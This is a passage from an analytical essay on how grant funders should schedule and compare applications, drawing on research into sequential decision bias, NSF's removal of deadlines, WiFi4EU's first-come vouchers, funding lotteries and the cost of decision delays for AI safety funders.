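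The first group studied was 357 US asylum judges, whose courts assigned them cases at random. Across about 150,000 decisions, a judge was 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting the previous case than after denying it. The figure usually quoted, 3.3 points, comes from a subset of about 24,000 decisions, which covers consecutive cases of the same type on the same day and excludes judges who nearly always decided the same way. In a similar subset, judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum after two grants than after two denials. The average grant rate was 30%.

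Their second group was loan officers in India, who reviewed old loan applications in random order, six to a session. Officers who earned the same for every approval, good or bad, were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after approving the previous one. Among officers whose pay depended more on accuracy, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The third group was baseball umpires, whose calls the researchers could check against the measured path of the ball. Umpires were 1.5 points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike. The effect was 3.5 points for pitches near the edge of the strike zone and 0.2 points for obvious ones.

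Grant reviewers work under some of the conditions that made the effect larger. Proposals close to the funding bar are ambiguous, like pitches at the edge of the strike zone, and reviewers rarely earn more for being right. But the effect was smaller among experienced judges and among loan officers who spent longer on a file. A specialist who spends an afternoon on each proposal may therefore be less susceptible than someone who reads thirty in a day.

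In *Daily Horizons*, Simonsohn and Gino (2013) found a similar pattern in scores. They analysed 9,323 interviews that 31 interviewers conducted with applicants to an American business school, at an average of 4.5 a day. If the day's earlier applicants had scored one standard deviation higher, the next applicant scored about 0.075 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5. An applicant would have needed about 30 more points on the GMAT, the standard admissions test, to make up for this. Simonsohn and Gino suggest that interviewers wanted each day's scores to look like those of the whole applicant pool.

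Simonsohn received the data for this study through Gino. In 2023, Harvard asked for four of Gino's other papers to be retracted over concerns about data tampering, though Gino denied wrongdoing. On Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where Gino's collaborators reviewed their joint work, Simonsohn reported that a partial check of the original files had found no sign of tampering. But Simonsohn could not get the university to confirm the data, so this study's finding deserves less weight than that of Chen and colleagues.

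If the explanation is right, funding rounds could cause the same error on a larger scale. A funder with four rounds a year might feel that each should produce one or two grants, regardless of the batch's quality, and so choose weaker proposals overall, just as it would if it divided its budget in advance.

Some of this behaviour would be correct for a funder with a fixed budget. In the twenty-applicant example, approving the first project instead of rejecting it should lower the second applicant's chance of approval from 29% to 24%. But a reviewer's strictness should depend on how much money and how many applicants remain. A reviewer who becomes stricter because the last decision was a yes, and relaxes again two applications later, is making a mistake.

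Another possible error is contrast, where a decent proposal looks weak because the reviewer has just read a brilliant one. These studies give it little support. The loan officers were no harsher after a file they had rated highly, and asylum judges were no harsher after a strong case, once the researchers accounted for the previous decision. Simonsohn and Gino expected contrast to be clearest in ratings of specific qualities such as communication, but found no clear effect there. However, Chen and colleagues could not completely rule it out, and other researchers have found contrast effects in speed dating and investment.

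### A batch also has an order

A round can still have these problems, because reviewers have to read the batch in some order. If they decide on each proposal before reading the next, the funder makes applicants wait without comparing their proposals.

Criscuolo and colleagues (2021), in *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions*, studied a panel that worked this way. Five senior managers at a large professional service firm met four times a year to fund research projects proposed by staff. The projects were small; one applicant asked for £48,000 to develop software to predict how windows behave in an explosion. Panel members received a booklet of all the proposals a few days before each meeting. At the meeting, they went through it in order and decided each case before moving on. If they overspent, they could go back and trim earlier awards, but one member said this was quite rare.

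The panel's secretary varied the order of proposals in ways unrelated to their quality, so the researchers could estimate the effect of order from 588 decisions made between 2006 and 2008. When the panel had just funded a project, the next one to receive money got a 23% smaller share of what it had requested. Towards the end of a meeting, the reduction was 55%. The panel also seemed less likely to fund the next project at all, although the evidence was weaker.

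Criscuolo and colleagues attribute the larger effect late in meetings to fatigue. That is plausible, but the business school interviewers also reacted more strongly as the day went on, even though they saw only four or five people. Those interviewers may have been trying to balance their scores before the day ended. Criscuolo and colleagues also considered anchoring, in which the first case sets the scale for the rest. Meetings that opened with an unusually large request showed no clear difference, but this is weak evidence about meetings that opened with an unusually good one.

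Of the four studies, this one is the closest to grantmaking, since experts were awarding real money based on written proposals. A shortage of money probably doesn't explain the result, because the firm struggled to spend its research budget in most years. But the study covered a single panel, which used no scores and funded small internal projects. A funder whose reviewers score every proposal before they meet might see a smaller effect.

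Batching is therefore useful only if reviewers go back and compare proposals. They could give provisional scores until they have read every proposal, then reread those near the cutoff before making decisions. Giving each reviewer a different random order would also help, because the same proposal would no longer follow strong ones for every reviewer.

Ranking makes it harder for reviewers to avoid comparing proposals, since they can't place the tenth without thinking about the other nine. In distributed review at the ALMA radio observatory in Chile, applicants rank one another's proposals without ties, while reviewers on ALMA's panels give scores. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) describes a measure of agreement that works for both methods. For every pair of proposals that the same two reviewers have read, agreement counts as 1 if they put the pair in the same order, 0 if they put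 it in opposite orders and 0.5 if either reviewer gave a tie. Random ordering would average 0.5. If reviewers' average agreement is close to that, a grantmaker has little reason to trust their ranking, however carefully they compared the proposals.

### The case for reading singly

Some reviewers think reading each proposal on its own against written criteria is more objective. The result then doesn't depend on who else applied that month, so a sound project doesn't suffer from being compared with an outstanding one. Comparing proposals may also draw attention to whatever is easiest to compare, such as budgets or publication counts, even when those differences hardly matter.

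This view is largely right for a funder with a flexible budget, which can hold every project to the same standard, but a funder with a fixed budget has to compare applicants somehow.

The claim that judging proposals singly is more objective is weaker. Asylum judges and loan officers considered cases one at a time, but the previous case still influenced their decisions. The NeurIPS reviewers had a written criterion but gave high scores about twice as often as it allowed. Reviewers can get some of the benefits of both methods by writing down independent scores before comparing proposals, which also leaves a record of any score that changed and why.

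A funder using rolling review could also give reviewers a standard for comparison. It could keep a few past applications that fell just above or below its bar and have reviewers read each new proposal next to them. Bohnet and colleagues' results make this reasonable to try, though their study compared current candidates with each other, not with past ones.

### Rating first, then comparing

Comparing every proposal with every other quickly becomes impractical. Twenty proposals make 190 pairs, and many of the comparisons would be wasted on projects with no chance of funding. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) propose starting with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to get a rough idea of which candidates are good, then gradually switching to comparisons between those near the cut. If the ratings left six proposals near the cut, reviewers would have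 only 15 pairs to compare.

Their model gives each project *i* an unknown quality θ*ᵢ*. The probability that a reviewer prefers project *i* to project *j* is

Φ(β(θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ*)),

where β measures the reviewer's precision and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If β is 1 and the projects differ by 1, the reviewer picks the better one 84% of the time. If they differ by 0.2, this falls to 58%, and a majority of three independent reviewers would still be right only 62% of the time. A rating works in the same way, except that the reviewer compares the project with a private threshold instead of another project.

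After each answer, the method updates its estimates for all the projects. If reviewers prefer A to B, B to C and C to D, the estimated probability that A is better than D also rises, although nobody has compared them. The method then calculates how much quality the selection could lose because of the remaining uncertainty. For a project currently selected, this is the expected amount by which its true quality falls below the cutoff, and for a project currently rejected, it is the expected amount by which its true quality exceeds the cutoff. The method chooses the next question that should reduce the total expected loss most per unit of reviewer time, so reviewers soon stop getting questions about clear winners and losers. Near the end, it switches to questions whose answers could immediately change the final selection.

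Goldberger and Rudi tested this in simulations, where it beat the few existing alternatives. They have not shown that it works with grant reviewers, who may lack the expertise to compare two proposals from different fields. Comparison could still save time. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* estimates that sorting ten short texts would take about an hour, or six minutes each, compared with 15 minutes to score one. It also cautions that rankings are not inherently more informative than scores, and that nobody has measured how accurately reviewers would sort these texts.

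Comparisons can also show only that one project is better than another, not that either is worth funding. This matters for funders that can save money for later, because a funder relying on comparisons alone would spend its whole budget even in a weak round. To decide when to stop funding projects, it needs to rate them against an outside standard.

### When scores overlap

A funding round can't separate proposals more finely than the reviewers' scores allow, however reviewers arrive at those scores. Suppose a funder can award three grants among five proposals, and three reviewers score each proposal out of 10.

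| Proposal | Scores | Average | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9, 9, 10 | 9.33 | 9–10 |
| B | 6, 8, 8 | 7.33 | 6–8 |
| C | 6, 7, 8 | 7.00 | 6–8 |
| D | 5, 7, 8 | 6.67 | 5–8 |
| E | 2, 3, 4 | 3.00 | 2–4 |

If the funder ranks proposals by average score, it funds A, B and C, although C beats D by only one point from one reviewer. The reviewers clearly prefer A to the others and clearly reject E, but their scores provide very little basis for choosing among B, C and D.

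Several funders now use lotteries in such cases. The Health Research Council of New Zealand and the Volkswagen Foundation have used the simplest kind, which draws at random from every proposal above a minimum standard. If A, B, C and D all pass, each has a 75% chance of a grant, so the funder rejects the outstanding proposal a quarter of the time. The Swiss National Science Foundation limits its lottery to proposals near the cut. It estimates a range for each proposal and sets a line at the estimate for the last one it could afford, here C's 7.00. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the line, rejects those whose whole range is below it and draws lots among the rest. If the funder used the reviewers' lowest and highest scores as the range, A would be certain of a grant, and B, C and D would each have a two-in-three chance of getting one of the two remaining grants.

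Goldberg and colleagues developed a method, MERIT, for setting these probabilities. It treats two proposals as indistinguishable if their ranges overlap. It considers every ranking consistent with the ranges and chooses the probabilities that maximize the expected number of truly top proposals funded in the worst case. In this example, it gives the same result as the Swiss rule. If the funder picks A, B and C without a lottery, it can count on only two correct choices, because D might be better than one of them. Funding A and drawing two of B, C and D by lottery gives an expected 1 + 2 × 2/3 = 2.33 correct choices, whichever two of the three are best. The simpler lottery that includes A gives 2.25. In more complicated cases, MERIT and the Swiss rule can differ, but MERIT never funds a proposal while rejecting one whose range lies entirely above it.

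But a lottery does not generally improve the average result. Goldberg and colleagues proved that if the funder has a complete and correct probability model of how reviews relate to quality, some non-random choice is always at least as good in expectation. If C's slightly higher average makes it at all more likely to be better than D, the funder should pick C. In their simulations based on reviews from the Swiss foundation and two machine-learning conferences, MERIT did about as well as existing methods on average and better in the worst case. The argument for a lottery is stronger when the funder has reason to distrust its averages, for example because its reviewers tend to mark down unusual ideas. A lottery can also save the time that panels spend arguing over near-ties.

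The result also depends on how the funder sets the ranges. If a range runs from the lowest score to the highest, adding reviewers can widen it but never narrow it, so more evidence may make proposals harder to tell apart. A confidence interval usually narrows as reviews accumulate, but it requires the kind of model that Goldberg and colleagues doubt funders can rely on.

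## How deadlines and queues change who applies and when

The calculations so far assume that the same twenty people apply whichever procedure the funder uses. In practice, the procedure affects who applies, when they apply and how finished their proposals are. Researchers facing a deadline do most of the writing shortly before it. Without a deadline, they can wait until the proposal is ready, so they may apply a year later or not at all. If the money goes to whoever applies first, researchers have a reason to apply as soon as they have a proposal that will pass, even if they could still improve it.

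These responses can matter more than the order in which the funder decides. Suppose that dropping a deadline cuts the number of applicants from twenty to twelve. If the eight who stay away are the weakest, the best five in a year-end round still total 4.29. If they are a random eight, the best five total only 3.85 on average. That loss of 0.44 is nearly three times the 0.16 that the funder lost by deciding on applications one at a time with the best moving bar.

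### Writing to a deadline, or waiting until ready

Fox and colleagues describe a 2016 model by Durakiewicz, an NSF programme director, that accurately reproduced the pattern of submissions to the agency. Durakiewicz assumed that applicants' effort rises hyperbolically as the deadline approaches, slowly for months and then very steeply at the end. Having more time doesn't necessarily help. Australia's medical research council had one deadline a year, in March, and applicants knew the date all year, but 88% of 215 surveyed applicants agreed that they restricted their holidays to write proposals.

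A deadline can also make people more likely to finish a task. In two randomised experiments, people given a month to file a pension form or appeal against a court judgment were more likely to intend to do it than people given no deadline. For very short tasks, the effect can reverse. In a trial with 2,133 people, slightly fewer responded to a request in the first three days if they had a week to respond than if they had no deadline. A grant proposal is more like the pension form, because it takes effort and is easy to postpone.

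A proposal without a deadline competes for researchers' time with proposals to other funders. One researcher told Fox and colleagues' interviewers that they had spent six to nine months on each of several proposals with deadlines, and two years on an NSF proposal without one. Two others said their universities' grants offices handled proposals without deadlines last, though two researchers at another institution had not noticed this. Some found that teams drifted without a date to work towards. Most of the researchers interviewed still preferred having no deadline, and one valued the time to think a problem through "from front to back".

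A funder could therefore drop deadlines to get either fewer applications or more. NSF received more than 43,000 proposals in 2021 and wanted to reduce the load on its staff and reviewers. Another funder in the study wanted more proposals and removed its deadlines so that researchers who missed one would not give up on applying. A small AI safety fund may have more in common with the second funder, especially if few people know it exists.

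### What happened when the NSF dropped deadlines

NSF first tried removing proposal deadlines in 2012, in a small geoscience programme for instruments and facilities. In 2015 it removed the twice-yearly deadlines from four more geoscience programmes. Those four programmes received 804 proposals in 2014 and 327 in the first 11 months without deadlines, according to a report in *Science* quoted in OSP Fordham's *Experiment shows eliminating deadlines dramatically reduces submissions* (2016).

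The number of proposals fell by 59%, but this compares 11 months with a full year. At the same monthly rate, the programmes would have received about 357 proposals in 12 months, a fall of 56%. But they had taken no submissions for the three months before the change, which should have created a backlog. If those three months are included, the annual rate was about 280, a fall of 65%.

Later evaluations found similar falls. Across the studies that Fox and colleagues reviewed in 2022, the number of proposals fell by between 35% and 63%. The 35% fall was in one type of cybersecurity proposal, from 31 to 20. The 63% fall was in hydrology, where annual submissions dropped from about 240 to 88. Staff impressions varied more widely. One programme director put the fall at about 20%, while a deputy division director described a 50% drop in the first year, followed by a recovery to 60–65% of the original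 number.

Proposals came in more evenly through the year, although small peaks remained in August or December. In biology, the average number of proposals per panel member fell from 3.9 in 2016 to 1.7 in 2021, partly because panels had moved online.

If the missing proposals had mostly been rushed or hopeless, the remaining ones should have been much better. The evidence on this is mixed.

| NSF area | Reviewers' ratings | With deadlines | Without deadlines |
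| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | Exceptional | 13% | 15% |
| Engineering | Underperformed | 35% | 30% |
| Biology | Very good to excellent | about 29% | about 22% |
| Cybersecurity | Fair/poor or poor | 6% | 14% |

These shares don't show how many strong proposals disappeared. If engineering submissions fell by 35%, the smallest fall in the review, there would have been 65 proposals after the change for every 100 before it. The number rated exceptional would have dropped from 13 to about 10, and the number in the lowest category from 35 to about 20. Weak proposals would have fallen by a larger percentage than strong ones, but the programme would still have lost about a quarter of its best. In biology, the same fall would have halved the number in the top category, from 29 to 14.

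Reviewers may have graded differently once they had fewer proposals to read, so these numbers are rough. Some of the lost proposals were certainly of little value, since in the four geoscience programmes researchers resubmitted fewer rejected proposals and NSF returned far fewer for breaking its rules. But the ratings don't support the idea that removing a deadline filters out only bad proposals.

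Funding rates rose in every area that reported them. In one biology division the rate went from about 16% to 33%, and in another it rose by only one percentage point. With a fixed budget and similar grant sizes, the increase follows from the fall in applications and is little evidence about quality. One staff member worried that politicians who set NSF's budget, who often look at the funding rate, might take a big rise as a sign that the agency needed less money.

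The rise may not have lasted. *NSF BIO Shares Updates on 'No Deadline' Policy Metrics* (Charalambakis, 2024) reported that biology still received fewer proposals than before its 2018 change, but its funding rate had stayed at about 20%. If both are right, biology was also making fewer awards. Larger grants could be part of the reason, since the median biology award grew from $500,000 to $600,000 between 2018 and 2020.

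None of the evaluations found a substantial shift in the shares of applicants who were women, underrepresented minorities or early-career researchers, and Charalambakis reported the same for biology in 2024. However, in engineering and biology, proposals came from fewer institutions. Some researchers feared that early-career scientists would keep polishing their proposals and miss chances to apply. The interviews provide little evidence about universities that give applicants less support, because all six university-based researchers worked at leading research universities.

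Fox and colleagues rated all nine studies that tried to estimate effects as weak causal evidence. They still thought deadlines probably explained at least part of the changes, because volume, funding rates and reviewer workload moved in the same direction across programmes. The fall in volume is the most convincing result, since it was large and immediate. The quality results are too inconsistent to support a claim in either direction.

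The programmes kept expert review, so these results concern open intake, not first-come approval. They also kept other controls. For example, according to NSF's *FAQ* for its mathematical biology programme, the agency does not announce panel dates, and applicants must wait 12 months before resubmitting a rejected proposal.

Open intake works more like first-come approval if a programme spends its budget too early. Of the two NSF programme directors mentioned earlier, only one held money back, so the other's applicants had a reason to hurry. Staff at another funder suggested spreading the budget over the year and delaying some final decisions if needed. None of the NSF evaluations separated programmes that held money back from those that didn't, so they can't show how much these reserves affected when people applied.

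### The 2026 calls

NSF has since extended open intake to much of its basic research funding. In August 2026 it published 12 calls worth more than $1.5 billion in total. Five of them, in the mathematical and physical sciences, cover more than 40 programmes and have no deadlines. A separate geosciences call replaces 15 earlier funding opportunities and also accepts proposals at any time.

| Field | Expected funding | Expected awards | Annual limit per person |
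| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geosciences | $110 million | 200–350 | None |
| Physics | $180 million | 300 | None |
| Chemistry | $150 million | 300 | Two proposals |
| Materials | $100 million | 200–300 | One proposal |

Some of these fields already had open intake. An earth science programme had it in 2024, according to NSF's *Structure and Physics of the Solid Earth (SPSE)* (2024). In materials research, NSF's *Division of Materials Research* (2022) combined open intake with an annual limit on submissions and advised researchers to avoid applying between mid-April and mid-June.

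NSF's *Geosciences Research* (2026) sets no limit on how many proposals a person or institution may submit, while NSF's *MPS Materials Research Programs (MPS Materials)* (2026) allows each researcher to lead or co-lead only one proposal per fiscal year across eight programmes. A researcher who applies in November and is rejected in the spring must normally wait until October to try again, which is a strong reason not to submit an unfinished proposal. Withdrawn proposals do not count towards the limit.

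Chemistry's limit is two proposals a year, but it covers more people. Under NSF's *MPS Chemistry Research Programs (MPS Chem)* (2026), being named as senior or key personnel on a colleague's proposal counts toward a researcher's limit. If someone appears on two proposals, at least one must be collaborative or have several investigators. These rules make it harder for a group to get around the limit by taking turns as the lead applicant.

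Physics has no limit, but many of its programmes give target dates. NSF's *MPS Physics Research Programs (MPS Physics)* (2026) warns that proposals arriving after a target date may have to wait for the next panel cycle. A copy of a 2025 computing call on Granted AI, a grant-listing website, has similar dates in September and February. Applicants can still apply after such a date, but anyone who wants a quick decision will treat it as a deadline. The 2015 results may therefore overstate how much proposal volume will fall in programmes with target dates, since researchers and their grants offices again have a date to work towards.

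### Racing for the front of the queue

The European Union's WiFi4EU programme approved applications on a first-come basis, and demand far exceeded its budget. It gave municipalities €15,000 vouchers to install free public Wi-Fi. Municipalities registered in advance, then applied through an online portal once a call opened. The programme checked their eligibility but did not compare their plans.

| Call | Vouchers | Early applications | Total applications |
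| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2018, cancelled | none awarded | 5,000 within seconds | about 11,000 |
| November 2018 | 2,800 | 3,500 in 5 seconds | 13,198 |
| April 2019 | 3,400 | no figure | about 10,000 |
| September 2019 | 1,780 | 2,000 in 2 seconds | over 11,000 |
| June 2020 | 947 | over 3,000 in 5 seconds | over 8,600 |

The figures for the cancelled call come from Hetting, writing for an industry website. The figures for the first five seconds in November 2018 come from slides by Accordino of the European Commission. The European Commission's *The winners of the third WiFi4EU call announced* (2019) contains the September 2019 figures, and aconium's *WiFi4EU winners of the fourth call published* contains those for June 2020.

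In three of the four completed calls, applications outnumbered vouchers within five seconds. Before the April 2019 call, Portugal's communications regulator advised councils to apply at the very first moment, Agroportal reported. This was sound advice for a single council, but it couldn't help councils as a group, because one that applied faster only pushed another down the queue.

The race to apply first also made small technical faults important. Mobile Europe's *Technical error halts WiFi4EU tender* reports that a software flaw in the first call let some municipalities apply before the opening time and prevented others from applying after it. The Commission cancelled the call because applicants had not competed on equal terms, and moved its vouchers to the next call. A fault lasting a few minutes would hardly matter in a competition that stays open for a month and compares applications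 afterwards.

The November 2018 WiFi4EU call awarded vouchers in order of application, within country limits. Each participating country was guaranteed at least 15 vouchers if enough of its municipalities applied, and none could receive more than 224. The European Commission's *Preliminary results of the first WiFi4EU call* (2018) lists 3,202 applications from Italy and 23 from Denmark. At most 7% of the Italian applicants could win, while at least 65% of the Danish ones would if they were eligible. The limits gave the Commission some control over where the money went, but within a country such as Italy the fastest applicants still won.

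Some winners may not have been ready to use the money. The four completed calls offered 8,927 vouchers, but the *WiFi4EU* page of HaDEA, the EU agency responsible for the programme, lists only 7,237 beneficiaries. The gap suggests that many vouchers went unused or returned to the budget. A municipality has little reason to check first whether it can complete the project when applying takes a second and waiting means losing the voucher.

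A race for research grants would be slower, because a proposal takes longer to prepare than an online form. It would favor people who heard about the call early, had an old proposal to reuse or employed someone to write applications. As in the earlier example of a surge, the effect on quality depends on whether the first applicants have better projects.

Applicants do not need to rush if they expect the money to last. EuroHPC awards its small computing allocations first come, first served, but users who have no reason to expect capacity to run out can apply when their work is ready. Rolling review also weakens the incentive to apply early if the funder reserves money for later in the year and applicants know it, because someone applying in September then has roughly the same odds as someone applying in March.

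Another solution is to stop rewarding speed. Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2021) studied this for free appointments at public offices, such as visa interviews, in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems*. Under first-come booking, scalpers reserve appointments in false names and look for buyers. When they find one, they cancel the booking and immediately rebook the slot in the buyer's name. They can do this because they are faster than ordinary users.

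Hakimov and colleagues proposed collecting requests over a fixed period and then allocating appointments by lottery. Cancelled appointments go into a later lottery, so a scalper who cancels one can't be sure their customer will get it. Their model predicts that scalpers will profit from first-come booking when demand is high enough, but stay out of the lottery system. Laboratory experiments confirmed both predictions.

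Grants for named projects are much harder to resell than appointments, so scalping is not the main worry for a research funder. Collecting requests in batches is still useful because it makes arrival time irrelevant within each period. WiFi4EU could have kept its country limits, accepted applications for two days and drawn the winners by lot. The Commission would have spent the same money without rewarding fast connections. It would still have needed to limit each municipality to one application, because extra entries improve the odds in a lottery. A research funder can also compare the applications it has collected and use a lottery only for near-ties.

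### Do AI-written applications bring the volume back?

The evaluations in the 2022 NSF review cover years before ChatGPT's release, when researchers had to do most of the work of writing a proposal. Language models can now draft one in minutes. If people stopped applying because they kept putting off the writing once there were no deadlines, faster drafting could bring many of them back. It would help less with other causes, such as waiting for experimental results, collaborators or a university's approval.

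Funders have begun to see very large numbers of applications from individual researchers. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, announced a limit of six applications per lead researcher per year, effective that September, and said it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI. It said some researchers had submitted large numbers of applications, possibly written with AI, including more than 40 from one person in a single round. NIH described these researchers as a small minority, so its announcement is better evidence of what AI makes possible than of a general surge in applications.

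The EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships received 17,058 applications in 2025, 65% more than the year before. AI tools and cuts to research funding elsewhere may both have contributed, but the totals don't show how much either did. Growth in applications to the Long-Term Future Fund is also hard to attribute, because the number of people interested in AI safety was growing too.

An increase of this size could easily hide the effect of dropping a deadline. If applications to a programme fell by 40% and then grew by 65%, they would be back at 99% of their original level. But the fellowships have an annual deadline, and most NIH programmes have deadlines too, so their figures can't show whether AI has removed the difference between programmes with and without deadlines. If AI increases applications everywhere, a programme without deadlines could still receive fewer than it would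 with them. Testing this would require comparing the two kinds of programme over the same years since 2022.

NSF's limits on submissions aren't clear evidence that AI-written proposals are a problem either. The materials programmes already had a limit in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, and neither the materials call nor the chemistry call of 2026 mentions AI-written proposals as a reason. The limits would still help against such proposals by stopping one person from submitting dozens, but they don't address an increase in the number of applicants. Some of that increase may be welcome, since AI also helps capable researchers who write poorly in English or have no grants office.

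First-come approval is the procedure most vulnerable to applications that take little effort to write. In the first example, with twenty applicants, the money ran out in May. Suppose AI doubles the number of applicants to forty and helps all of them meet the basic standard. If they apply evenly through the year, the money runs out in mid-February, with the fifth qualifying application. If they all know that the money will run out, most will apply in the first week, in a rush like the one for WiFi4EU.

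In a funding round, the extra applications take up reviewers' time but don't take money from better projects unless reviewers mistake polish for quality. A funder using rolling review can also handle them if it notices the increase and raises its standard for approval. In both cases, reviewers need to find out what an applicant can do, for instance by looking at past work or holding a short interview, because a well-written proposal is no longer much evidence of effort or skill.

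## What waiting for a decision costs

Projects can lose value while their applicants wait for a decision. The calculations so far leave out this loss, valuing a project the same whether it is funded in March or December. Applicants usually wait longer in a funding round than under rolling review, so the projects chosen in a round have to be better to make up for the delay.

### How long a round takes

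Suppose a funder holds a round every *T* months and takes *R* months after each cut-off to decide. Someone who applies just before a cut-off waits *R* months, and someone who applies just after one waits *T* + *R*. If applications arrive steadily, the average applicant waits *T*/2 months for the next cut-off and *T*/2 + *R* months in total.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors, holds one main round a year. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by someone who recommended grants in the 2026 round, puts the time from deadline to decision at five months. An applicant would therefore wait 11 months on average and 17 at worst, including the time until the next deadline. Habryka planned a round every three months for *Lightcone Commons*, with two months of review, so the average wait would be 3.5 months and the longest 5.

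Few funders' records would show average waits this long, because most people apply shortly before a deadline. If everyone applied in the last week, the recorded wait would be close to *R*. But a researcher who is ready in June and holds the proposal until April has still lost ten months, unless they used the time to improve it.

Cutting a month from review shortens every applicant's wait by a month, but holding rounds a month closer together shortens the average wait by only two weeks. When a commenter objected to a wait of two to five months, Habryka replied that he hoped to move to monthly rounds, with decisions in two to three weeks on average. Applicants would wait two weeks on average for the cut-off, which leaves at most a week for review. The platform's second round has a cut-off three weeks before it closes. With that much review, applicants in monthly rounds would wait about five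 weeks on average.

Applicants then have to wait for the money. SFF (2026) says payment takes about 20 business days for grants to charities, but reviews by the donor's fund can add one to three months. Lightcone Commons told applicants to expect payment within a month of the decision.

### Rolling review can be slow too

Rolling review removes the wait for a cut-off, but applications can still pile up. In the simplest model of a queue, applications arrive at random, and reviewers handle them one at a time, with some taking much longer than others. If reviewers can handle *μ* applications a month and *λ* arrive, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) months. A fund that can review 20 a month and receives 10 takes three days on average. If it receives 18, the average rises to 15 days, at 19 it is a month, and at 21 the queue keeps growing.

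A fund that has kept up for years can therefore fall badly behind after a small increase in applications. The Long-Term Future Fund had a large increase, from 211 applications in 2020, when it held three rounds a year, to 878 in the year to March 2023, after it had switched to rolling review. Its managers mostly worked on it for three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs. After the switch, they had to keep up with individual deadlines all year instead of planning for one busy stretch at a time.

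The fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, and its mean across all years was 54 days. These figures cover different periods, but the gap suggests that a minority of applicants waited a very long time. The typical applicant probably still heard back sooner than under the old system, in which applicants waited an average of two months just for a cut-off.

Rounds don't solve a shortage of reviewers either, because reviews can run late. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation, closed two AI safety calls in May 2026 and planned to decide that summer. It had announced no awards by 1 November, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals. Most of the figures below come from this guide.

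| Programme | Time to decision | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BlueDot Impact, grants up to $20,000 | 5 days | Average |
| Falcon Fund | About a week | Stated |
| BlueDot Impact, career transition grants | 12 days | Average |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | 21 days for a decision or an invitation to a call | Target |
| BlueDot Impact, seed grants | About 4 weeks | Stated |
| SFF, advance grants | A few weeks to a month for most | Stated |
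| Transformative AI Fund | 6–8 weeks, but longer in late 2026 | Stated |
| Coefficient Giving, capacity-building call | Within 3 months | Stated |
| Foresight Institute | About 3 months after the deadline | Stated |
| SFF, 2026 main round | 161 days after the deadline | Actual |

The fastest programmes mostly make small grants, which need less checking, so the table doesn't show that rolling review itself makes funders fast. Reviewers may also become scarcer. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, describes tens of billions of dollars of planned giving that depends on a tiny number of advisers. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's departing head doubts that evaluators' hours are the largest bottleneck and thinks the field has a greater need for people who notice neglected considerations. Both could be right, but evaluators' hours determine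 the length of the queue.

### Speed or certainty

Some applicants care less about how long they wait than about knowing when the wait will end. *Uncommon career advice* is by someone who had shut down an AI safety organisation, partly to avoid applying for grants again, and who would rather expect an answer in 90 days and get it in 85 than expect it in 30 and get it in 35. Publishing an average response time doesn't help much, since an applicant who has waited five days longer than the average can't tell whether the answer will come tomorrow or in two months.

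Their solution was fixed rounds with a decision date the funder could easily meet. A grantmaker replied that some of the most valuable grants need very quick answers, and that applications vary a lot in how long they take to evaluate. In a round, easy cases wait for hard ones, and the funder may have to reject a promising project because it can't finish investigating in time.

When the Long-Term Future Fund returned to rounds, it promised applicants an answer by 31 March 2025 and expected to pay most grants by 30 April. A funder using rolling review could also set a deadline, such as guaranteeing each applicant an answer within 60 days, if it had enough reviewers.

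### How much delay better choices can justify

The twenty-applicant example can show how long a wait is worthwhile. Suppose each project loses 2% of its remaining value for every month its applicant waits, so that after *w* months it is worth 0.98*ʷ* of its original value. A single round yields a total of 4.29 and the best moving bar yields 4.13. The round breaks even when

4.29 × 0.98*ʷ* = 4.13,

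which gives *w* = ln(4.29/4.13)/−ln(0.98), or about 1.9 months. This is the extra wait, on top of whatever time reviewers need under either procedure. If the round makes applicants wait any longer, the funder would do better with the moving bar.

The answer depends heavily on the alternative and on the monthly loss.

| Extra wait a round can justify, compared with | 1% a month | 2% a month | 5% a month | 10% a month |
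| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best moving bar | 3.8 months | 1.9 months | 0.7 months | 0.4 months |
| Fixed bar of 0.65 | 7.5 months | 3.7 months | 1.5 months | 0.7 months |
| Fixed bar of 0.75 | 14 months | 7.2 months | 2.8 months | 1.4 months |
| First five applicants | 54 months | 27 months | 11 months | 5.1 months |

Almost any batch round is worth waiting for if the funder would otherwise fund whoever applies first, but a funder that already sets a good bar for approving applications as they arrive should find a round worth the wait only if it is quick.

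A single round in December makes applicants wait six months on average, even if reviewers decide immediately. If projects lose 2% of their value a month, the annual round's total falls from 4.29 to 3.81, which is less than the moving bar or the better fixed bar achieves but more than the fixed bar of 0.75 does. Four quarterly rounds start lower, at 4.00, but lose less to waiting and finish at 3.88. Quarterly rounds do better than the annual one once projects lose more than about 1.6% a month.

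These results assume the funder can judge quality perfectly. In the earlier variant where reviewers' scores predicted only half as much of the difference in quality, the round's advantage over the moving bar would justify a delay of only 1.2 months. If comparing proposals side by side also improved reviewers' judgement as much as that example assumed, the figure would rise to 3.7 months. A large programme has less reason to wait. With 200 applicants and 50 grants, the round's advantage over the simple top-*j*/*t* rule would justify a delay of about two weeks.

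The effect of waiting also depends on whether projects lose value or applicants leave. If projects keep their full value but 2% of the waiting applicants give up each month, about two of the twenty will have left by December. The funder then picks the best five of the remaining eighteen, for a total of 4.21. That is still better than the moving bar, because the funder can replace people who leave before it decides. This assumes that applicants leave at random. Strong applicants may have more offers elsewhere, and if the two who left were the best of the year, the total would drop to 3.81.

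A funder should worry most about delays that harm the projects it later funds or drive away its best applicants. It could learn something about both by asking applicants who withdraw where they went and asking grantees what they would have done with an earlier answer.

### Evidence from fast and late funding

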